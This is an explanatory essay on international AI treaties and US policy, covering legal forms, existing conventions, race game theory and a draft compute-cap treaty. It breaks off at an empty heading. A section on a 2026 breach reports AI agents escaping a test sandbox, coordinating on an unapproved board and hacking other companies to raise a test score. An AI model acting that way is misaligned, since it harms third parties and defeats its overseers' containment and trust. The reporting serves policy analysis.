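# International AI Treaties and the US Preference for Bilateral and Unilateral Action

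## What is an AI treaty, and does one exist?

An AI treaty is an agreement in which states accept legal obligations about how they, and the companies under their laws, develop or use artificial intelligence. Many researchers and some governments want a treaty that would restrain the most powerful systems, but the United States under President Trump does not. In September 2025, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejects "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). Yet the same administration negotiates with China, its main rival, about the dangers of AI. How much these positions contradict each other depends on the type of agreement, and the types differ considerably.

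### Legal forms

A treaty is an agreement between states that creates obligations under international law, even if it is called a convention or protocol. A political commitment is a promise between governments that is not legally binding. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which has gained 21 signatories since 2024, has the form of a treaty. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable AI could do serious harm, is a political commitment. If a state breaks a treaty in force, it violates international law and the other parties may retaliate within limits, whereas ignoring a declaration causes embarrassment at most. The difference is smaller in practice, because most treaties have no court that can compel compliance and governments often keep non-binding promises that suit them.

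Agreements also differ in how many states take part, which doesn't determine whether they are binding. Action is multilateral when many states accept common rules or a common body, as the convention's signatories propose to do. A bilateral arrangement involves two states. In November 2024, for example, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a political commitment that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A unilateral measure is one that a single state takes under its own law, without seeking agreement from others. In June 2026, Washington cut off all foreign access to the most powerful models of the American developer Anthropic for two weeks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026).

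### How the United States joins an agreement, and how it leaves

American law uses the word "treaty" more narrowly than international law does. Under Article II of the Constitution, the president may make a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present concur. If all 100 are present, that means 67 votes, so 34 senators can block any treaty. After the Senate approves a treaty, the president still decides whether to ratify it.

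Most binding agreements that the United States enters are executive agreements, which never go through that vote. Congress can approve one by ordinary legislation, with a simple majority in each house. It did so in 1972 for the Interim Agreement with the Soviet Union on missile launchers, while the treaty limiting missile defences, signed the same day, went to the Senate. A president can also conclude an agreement on his own constitutional powers, as Jimmy Carter did in January 1981 to free the American hostages in Iran. That route is quick, but the Arms Control and Disarmament Act forbids the executive to accept militarily significant limits on American armaments without a Senate treaty or a further act of Congress, and nobody has settled whether an AI model could count as an armament. Private companies train the leading American models, so a president who promised another government a limit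 on training would also need a statute that let him impose it on those companies.

Non-binding commitments need no one's consent. The president or an official simply makes them.

The three forms are surprisingly alike when it comes to withdrawal. The Constitution does not mention it. When Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, some senators sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without ruling on who holds the power. Later presidents have also acted on their own. George W. Bush left the missile-defence treaty in 2002, and Trump left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. Congress has pushed back in one prominent case, passing a law in 2023 that bars a president from leaving NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Executive agreements are at least as easy to leave. Barack Obama joined the Paris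 climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote, Trump took the country out in 2020, Biden brought it back in 2021, and Trump withdrew again in his second term. A non-binding deal does not even require notice. Trump dropped the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran by announcement in May 2018.

A Senate treaty is much harder to enter than the alternatives and only a little harder to leave. It mostly adds a notice period, political consequences for breaking a formal obligation, and any domestic statute passed to carry it out, which stays law until Congress repeals it. A foreign government considering an American promise on AI would have reason to care more about that statute than about whether the document is called a treaty.

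### What a limit would apply to

Four technical terms recur in almost every proposal. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary today.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Lawmakers like it because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can predict exactly what the model will be able to do. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

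An AI chip is a processor built for training and running large models, such as Nvidia's H100 or H200. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used in training, though real training runs achieve perhaps 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would take about a month to reach the European threshold.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone with the hardware can then run it, alter it or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

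### The Council of Europe convention

No treaty in force limits the development of frontier models. The best-known legal text on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, is not in force and would not limit that development if it were.

The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It covers AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Under nearly all of its obligations, each party "shall adopt or maintain measures" towards an end such as transparency, equality, privacy or accountability for harm, and chooses the measures itself. Some provisions are more concrete. People whose rights are significantly affected by an AI system must be able to get enough information to contest its decisions, and must be able to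 complain to an authority. Parties must seek to ensure, where the context calls for it, that people know when they are dealing with a machine. They must also run a risk-management system that includes testing AI systems before first use "where appropriate".

One clause, in Article 16, requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The clause requires only an assessment, which each state makes for itself, and it applies to uses of AI rather than the building of models.

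The exemptions matter more for frontier AI than the obligations do. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with rights. It would therefore normally not cover a company or defence ministry that trains a frontier model and keeps it in-house.

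The convention treats private companies more lightly, even after release. States must apply it to public authorities and to firms acting for them, but for the rest of the private sector each party declares whether it will apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". According to the Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway chose the principles and Ukraine chose other measures. The European Union declared that it would apply the principles through its AI Act. The Act is probably the closest thing now in operation to an international restraint on frontier developers, since it binds 27 countries and applies to foreign firms that sell there. It requires developers of models above the 10²⁵ threshold to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but it does not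 limit how large or capable a model may be.

The Council of Europe convention has mild enforcement provisions. Each party sets up its own independent oversight body and reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and the convention provides for no international inspectors. Any party may leave with three to four months' notice. The convention permits only one reservation, which lets federal states such as the United States limit their obligations to fit the division of powers between their central government and constituent states.

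The treaty enters into force three to four months after five parties have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. In late October 2026, Overheid.nl listed only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from states that are. The United States signed under Biden on the day the treaty opened for signature, but has not ratified it. A signature without ratification does not oblige a state to carry out a treaty. Customary international law requires only that the state not defeat the treaty's purpose, and that duty ends once the state makes clear that it will not join.

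The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed in June. One of its leaflets says that they include "all G7 members", which is true only if the European Union's signature counts for France, Germany and Italy, because none of the three is listed in the Dutch register. China is not listed either. Only Council of Europe members, the European Union and the outside states that helped write the treaty can sign it. Any other country, including China, needs an invitation after the treaty enters into force, and any existing party could veto the invitation.

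### A Chinese-led organisation

A second treaty may take effect sooner. On 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on 31 July.

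Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, points out that the agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force, so the organisation could begin work with three members while the other signatories decide whether to ratify. Its council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two thirds of the members present and voting. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), an article on a Russian business site, reports that the agreement has 38 signatories and takes effect on 26 November 2026. That date comes from one secondary report and deserves some caution.

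If it is right, the first AI treaty of wide membership to enter into force will restrict very little. The RCC, an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. Promoting safe AI is among the stated objectives, but none of the listed functions involves limiting models. The agreement could therefore be fully binding and still require its parties to do little more than run an organisation together.

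### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The UN's two new AI bodies are not based on a treaty. A September 2024 report by an advisory group to the Secretary-General recommended a scientific panel on AI, modeled on those for climate change and atomic radiation, and a regular policy meeting that would draw on the panel's work. The General Assembly created both by consensus in August 2025, after negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

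The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, whose task is to assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The resolution calls for a yearly report that informs policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments, companies and other interested groups, with sessions in 2026 and 2027. Its agenda covers safe development, the shortage of AI capacity in poorer countries, the compatibility of national rules, and AI's social and economic effects.

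Neither body can make rules, license a model, inspect a laboratory or penalise anyone. The General Assembly could not have given them power over national AI industries, because its resolutions on such subjects are recommendations. The scientific panel is partly modelled on the climate panel, which also lacked such power but whose findings shaped the negotiation of later treaties. Something similar could happen with AI, though the American refusal makes it less likely. CSIS judges that the refusal also substantially reduces the dialogue's relevance in the near term.

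Neither covers military AI. The Stimson Center notes that governments have discussed autonomous weapons in a separate expert group in Geneva for more than a decade. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a ban by 2026 on weapons that operate without human control. No such ban is in force, and one would restrict a class of weapons, not the general-purpose models that might run them.

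### The summit declarations

The remaining texts are political commitments from a series of AI summits that Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Bletchley Declaration is notable mainly because its signatories included both the United States and China, and because they acknowledged that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic" harm. They also committed to cooperate on understanding the risks and to meet again.

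At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments agreed to work towards shared thresholds for severe risk, but China did not sign the statement. The most specific promise of the summit series came from companies at the same meeting. Sixteen developers, including American firms and one from China, pledged to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below those levels. Each company sets its own threshold for this nominal limit on development and judges whether it has crossed it, and no government undertook to enforce the pledge.

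The later summits moved away from the subject. The Paris declaration of February 2025 dealt largely with inclusive and sustainable AI. China signed it, while the United States and Britain refused. In New Delhi a year later, the host government put development and access to the technology first, and dozens of governments, this time including the United States, endorsed a declaration that relied on voluntary initiatives.

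## Why would states want binding limits on advanced AI?

Each company that signed the Seoul pledge decides for itself how much risk is too much. Advocates of binding limits think companies and governments will judge this poorly even when they are careful and sincere, because they count only part of the harm.

States might want binding limits because a frontier model could do serious harm far from where it was built. Terrorists could use one to design a pathogen that spreads across borders. An AI system could also cause harm abroad if it acted against its operators' intentions and they could no longer stop or correct it, which researchers call loss of control. The gains from reaching the frontier first go mostly to the developer and its home state, as profit, military power and influence. Precautions take time, so a state that lets its companies hurry keeps most of the gain while other countries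 bear much of the danger. Every capable state has the same incentive, so together they take more risk than they would if they decided jointly. No government can regulate a company that operates wholly inside another country, so the usual remedy is an agreement between governments.

Each step of this argument could be wrong. If companies sold their best models cheaply everywhere, other countries would share the gains and have less reason to race. If the danger stayed within national borders, each government would have good reason to deal with it alone. The argument also assumes that slower development is safer, which is doubtful if researchers can only learn to control powerful systems by building them.

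### Why competitors cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this reasoning into a small mathematical model in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

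Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The reduction also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. These effects balance at s = μ/(en). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. When μ is at least en, every team takes full precautions.

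More competitors make the race more dangerous. With μ = 2 and full enmity, two teams take full precautions, but five teams choose a safety level of s = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Each of the five will probably lose, so it has little to fear from the risks it would run as winner. Halving the enmity among the five teams cuts the chance of disaster to 20 per cent.

Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. With μ = 2 and full enmity, two teams that know no one's capability, including their own, run no risk. If each knows only its own capability, the formulas give a 33 per cent chance of disaster, because a team that knows it is weak will gamble. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the chance is 42 per cent, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. But when enmity is low and capability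 matters little, full information can be safer than private information. When teams know only their own capability, adding teams sometimes reduces the risk.

This looks awkward for treaty advocates, most of whom want developers to disclose more. But *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows in a model that states compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close. More importantly, the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and cannot make or police an agreement. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time, and secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Parties to a treaty need to see whether the others have slowed down, but an inspector who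 can tell that will often also learn how capable they are.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose two states each choose whether to restrain their AI developers or race. Before accounting for risk, each state's payoff is 3 if both restrain their developers and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. A catastrophe would reduce each state's payoff by 20, whichever state caused it, so a 2 per cent chance of one lowers each state's expected payoff by 0.02 × 20 = 0.4. Mutual restraint carries no risk.

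| A state's choice | Before risk | Low risk: 2% with one racer, 4% with two | High risk: 6% with one racer, 10% with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains, as does the other | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Races while the other restrains | 4 | 4 − 0.4 = 3.6 | 4 − 1.2 = 2.8 |
| Restrains while the other races | 1 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 |
| Races, as does the other | 2 | 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

At the low risk, a state does better by racing, whatever the other state does. Its payoff is 3.6 instead of 3 if the other restrains itself, and 1.2 instead of 0.6 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1.2, although both would get 3 if they restrained themselves. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone cannot solve it, because each state gains 0.6 by breaking its word. Restraint requires enforcement with an expected penalty for racing of more than 0.6. If inspectors catch only half of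 all violations, the sanction must lower the violator's payoff by more than 1.2.

At the high risk, the best reply to restraint is restraint (3 against 2.8), and the best reply to racing is racing (0 against −0.2). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Neither state gains by racing if the other restrains, so each will restrain if it is confident enough that the other will too. If q is the probability that the other state restrains, the expected value of restraint is 3q − 0.2(1 − q) and that of racing is 2.8q. These are equal at q = 0.5, so a state that thinks its rival will probably race should race too.

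If the second racer added still more danger, so that the risk was 6 per cent with one racer and 12 per cent with two, a state would hold back even if its rival raced (−0.2 rather than −0.4), and nobody would need a treaty. Fudenberg and Koh found the same progression in their more elaborate model. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. In a middle range, both racing and "pacing" (keeping capabilities in step with safety) are stable, and when the risk is high, only pacing is. They model profit-maximising firms, but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

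### When the leader prefers the race

Rival states may not be equally matched. Suppose one state is ahead and expects to win, so it values racing alone at 5 and mutual racing at 4, but still values mutual restraint at 3. At the low risk, mutual racing is worth 4 − 0.8 = 3.2 to it, which is more than the 3 it would get from a treaty that everyone obeyed. Better inspections or stiffer penalties would therefore not persuade it to join.

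Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026, "We're leading now over China by a lot," and promised to keep it that way, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. If he believes this and thinks the risk is small, his refusal makes sense as self-interest. A leader in the example would prefer the treaty once it put the risk of mutual racing above 5 per cent, because its payoff from mutual racing, 4 − 20p, would fall below the treaty's 3. At 10 per cent it would want the treaty but also be tempted to cheat, since racing alone would bring it 3.8. A treaty that let it keep part of its lead would be worth more than 3 and might attract it even if it thought the risk was lower.

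The example also assumes that equal rivals lose by racing even without the risk of catastrophe. That is debatable, since a race could bring new medicines and faster growth to both. Fudenberg and Koh instead assume that both firms' profits rise when both advance. Two firms that are level with each other and with safety then prefer pacing only if the risk of disaster is at least (1 − g)(α − β), where α − β is the rate at which profits grow in a joint race and g is the speed of safety research as a share of racing speed. If profits would grow by 10 per cent a year and safety research moves half as fast as the racers, both firms prefer pacing once the yearly risk of disaster exceeds about 5 per cent. Below that, both are better off racing, and an agreement would be useful only if the race would also harm outsiders.

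### Is fear enough to stop a race?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans in nearly all intellectual work) would resemble a stag hunt, in that informed states that put survival first would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. The paper starts from its opponents' premise that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival has good reason to sabotage or bomb the project before it finishes, and a system that could defeat foreign armies could also destroy a state that lost control of it. This argument would probably trouble people who hold the premise, but it has much less force against the more ordinary view that AI will give the leading country a steady economic and military edge.

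*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest if the state fears loss of control enough. Under other conditions in the model, the leader pauses out of fear and the follower uses the opportunity to overtake. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Even so, the paper acknowledges that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited".

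*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that if the winner gains a large enough advantage, players race however big the shared catastrophe would be. The worked example shows how this can happen if we change it so that one racer creates a 6 per cent risk and a second adds nothing. A state whose rival is racing then gets 1 − 1.2 if it restrains and 2 − 1.2 if it races, so racing is better by 1. If the loss from catastrophe rises from 20 to 2,000, racing is still better by 1, because the state cannot escape the danger by holding back alone. Mutual restraint would also be stable, but neither state would want to be the first to hold back.

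Much therefore depends on what each side expects the other to do. The companion model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows each firm to suspect that its rival will never stop. When trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. Faster monitoring can even make things worse at middling levels of trust, since a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for that information before stopping itself. *Racing to Ruin* also notes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if all their competitors joined. Their statements fit a stag hunt, although such statements are easy to make.

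It is also disputed whether China is racing towards superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race. Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion, but this is a company's plan rather than the Chinese government's. If China is not yet racing, an American attempt to get there first could start the race it is meant to win. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts this among the main reasons not to make such an attempt.

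### The Hugging Face breach

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The companies included Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. The agents were trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

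The breach is good evidence for parts of the argument. OpenAI, a leading developer, failed to contain its agents during a test, when it should have been best prepared for trouble, and other companies bore the damage. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it also had to pause training, so developers have some private reason to be careful, although OpenAI acted after the harm. A smaller incident is better evidence that such harm can cross borders. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files, according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

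The breach is much weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe. The agents were trying to get a better test result, and METR found no larger aim behind the attack than understanding how the test's scorer worked. People noticed the intrusion and stopped it. Nobody can estimate from one such break-in how likely an AI system is to kill millions of people or permanently escape human control. But the breach does undermine the assurance that developers can safely study dangerous abilities in a contained environment, and many arguments against regulating them rely on that assurance.

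Rules that keep dangerous AI abilities from attackers can also keep them from defenders, which complicates the case for limits. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his company had defended itself with a Chinese AI model because comparable American tools were more restricted.

### Who is asking for limits, and for how much

The boldest of the well-known demands is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025 and which had more than 70,000 signatures by July 2026. The signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely, and strong public support. The statement does not mention a treaty or say who would enforce the ban, though a ban in one country would not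 stop development in others. Several groups have since drafted treaties that would apply across countries. The institute's polling found that 64 per cent of Americans want no superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. The poll deserves some suspicion because the institute campaigns on the issue, but Roussel and colleagues write that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports the finding.

Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, was more specific before the Security Council on 23 September 2026. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said developers should have to convince independent experts that a system is safe before they train it and again before they deploy it. He asked for licences, compulsory liability insurance, shared reporting of incidents, and safe designs "guaranteed by international agreements". Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs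 warn UN against unilateral AI control* described this as a call for binding frameworks. Bengio did not use the words "binding" or "treaty", but it is hard to see how licensing could work without legal force.

He also rejected the companies' claim that competition keeps them from slowing down. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." Altman told the same meeting that OpenAI was not locked in a race and had slowed down before. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models in the week or so since they first called for slower progress. All of this is consistent with the race model, in which a player can always restrain itself but is worse off for doing so. Bengio said that nobody should count on voluntary restraint. Amodei asked the council for common testing standards, better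 verification, and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

Governments have been more tentative. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that Canada, Germany, Norway, South Africa and 16 other countries issued a joint statement the day before Bengio spoke. They urged UN members to "explore" an international institution, which states could do without accepting any limits. The institution could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

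The letter "Pacing the Frontier" is a more modest proposal still, but its signatories know the technology unusually well. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed it by 29 July 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed it, according to the newsletter thezvi, which reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warn that AI may soon automate AI research and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace. They do not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The letter is strong evidence that insiders worry about racing, but only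 weak evidence that they would accept any particular limit.

### What if nobody knows the probability?

The arguments above rely on probabilities that nobody has measured. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment that Bengio chaired, records wide disagreement about how likely loss of control is. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe from racing and defend the figure with surveys of AI researchers. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of about 2,700 respondents gave the worst outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance, while median forecasts of human extinction were often around 5 per cent. These surveys show that worry is common in the field, but the 15 per cent figure is best read as an assumption because there are no past superintelligences to check the forecasts against.

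The probability of catastrophe matters more to some states than to others. In the worked example, equal rivals prefer mutual restraint at every level of risk, even zero, so the probability only determines whether their agreement needs enforcement or assurance. For a leader that would gain from mutual racing, it determines whether the leader wants an agreement at all. The leader's 5 per cent threshold also depends on the loss a catastrophe would cause, and if that loss were 100 instead of 20, the threshold would be 1 per cent. People who agree about the odds can therefore still disagree about the treaty because they picture different disasters. But an enormous imagined loss should not settle the matter regardless of the odds, because a treaty has its own dangers, such as delayed medicines or a secret violator gaining the advantage that everyone else gave up.

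Disagreement about the danger can itself lead states to race. If one state believes the low figures in the example and its rival believes the high ones, the first will race whatever the second does. The second would have held back alongside a partner it trusted, but it will then race as well. More assurance cannot help them, so they need either enforcement or a shared view of the danger.

The Safety Report describes governments as facing an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may impose costly rules against a danger that never appears, but if they wait for proof, the proof may come too late. One way to ease the dilemma is to agree now on limits that take effect only when AI systems reach a stated level of capability, so that governments that disagree about today's risk could sign the same text. Before the limits could take effect, someone would have to build ways to measure capability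 and check compliance, which is roughly what the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" want Washington to support.

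## What would the proposed treaties require?

The most detailed draft treaty so far limits training compute, because limits that take effect at a dangerous level of capability are hard to apply before training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out its 15 articles, with commentary on nearly all of them, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit with an unusually bleak view of the danger. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Readers who think the odds are much lower may find the draft extreme, but Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify it. They concede that it would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American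 lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and hurt financial markets.

### Who would run the MIRI treaty

The draft aims for worldwide membership but gives the United States and China control. They would be the first two members of an Executive Council that acts by consensus, so either could block a decision. A technical body would do the daily work. In an emergency, its director-general could immediately tighten the limits for 30 days. The council could amend the treaty without the consent of the other parties, who could only make suggestions and attend a review conference every three years.

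In return, the other parties could keep using and buying AI chips, which the coalition would try to deny to countries that stayed out. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but probably could not sign, because China claims it. The proposed solution is for Taiwan to accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

The draft's main obligation is not to develop superintelligence or let anyone else do so. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An inspector could hardly test for that, so the draft relies mainly on training limits and presumes that anyone who breaks them without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

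### The limits on training

A developer could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government would have to report the run beforehand and give the technical body access to all the code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing, even if the developer were from a third country. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft would forbid training, although the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. Models that existed before the treaty could stay in use, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

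A run takes less time with more chips. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in practice, so 1,000 of them perform 4 × 10¹⁷. Dividing 10²⁴ operations by that rate gives 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The same division gives the other times below.

| Training compute (FLOP) | What it marks | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Reporting and approval begin | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
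| 10²³ | Cap on further training of older models | 6 months | 3 days | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | Cap on new models | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Estimated compute of xAI's Grok 4 | 2,500 years | 40 years | 145 days |

The cap is well below the compute used to train many current models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already exceeded it by mid-2025, including two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. The largest training runs used far more. In 2025, Epoch AI, an outside research group that tracks training compute, estimated that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 500 times the cap. Newer models may have used more. Even the European Union's threshold is ten times the cap.

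### Registering the chips

A data centre with 100,000 H100s could exceed the cap in one working day, so countries could not trust each other's promises to obey it without monitoring how the chips were used. The draft requires every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each country would have to submit a register of these clusters with their locations, chip types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving chips, it would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval.

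The 16-chip threshold is meant to make secret training too slow to be worthwhile. The table's estimate of five years may be too long, because chips run faster with less precise numbers. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s using 8-bit numbers at half their top speed would need two years. At that speed, someone who secretly linked ten such clusters could finish in about ten weeks, which is why the draft also forbids networking small clusters together.

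Owners could keep their chips and continue to run existing models on them. But if inspectors could not tell whether a facility was training a forbidden model, its operators would have to switch the chips off. The coalition would also monitor chip factories, and the council could limit how many AI chips they make each year.

### What happens to a violator

A party that suspected another of cheating could ask for an explanation, due within five days, and then for a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's call, up to 20 times a year. But the council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own secret sites. For evidence about those sites, Scher and colleagues rely on other sources, including whistleblowers, who would receive asylum, and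 the two countries' intelligence agencies.

If the council found a violation, it could impose more monitoring, require the country to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any party could take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The other parties would promise not to retaliate.

The draft also permits such attacks on countries that never joined. It cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not obviously one. Two governments cannot remove a third country's legal protection by signing a treaty with each other. A threat to bomb data centres might deter a small state, but it is much less believable against the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons and most of the frontier developers.

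### How a state could leave, and when the limits would end

The MIRI treaty would have no end date. A party could withdraw with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, a formula familiar from arms control. A much less familiar condition is that the country would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. It could still face Protective Actions after leaving. An American president who wanted to leave in order to race would have little reason to obey these conditions.

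The authors suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) and agree that their methods would work for superintelligence. They think this could take decades.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes an easier exit from a hypothetical compute cap signed by China and the NATO countries. The treaty would run for a fixed term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap, and signatories could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest build of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. A longer wait could let a country outside the treaty catch up before a signatory was free to respond.

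Both designs have drawbacks. The MIRI terms would deter governments that are unsure of the danger, because they could not change their minds without losing their AI industries. A fixed term is more attractive, but companies could prepare for a burst of training on the day it expired and lobby against renewal. There is also no good model to copy. Finke surveyed nuclear, biological and environmental treaties, among others, and found none that specified the conditions under which the whole treaty would end.

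### When algorithms improve but the cap stays the same

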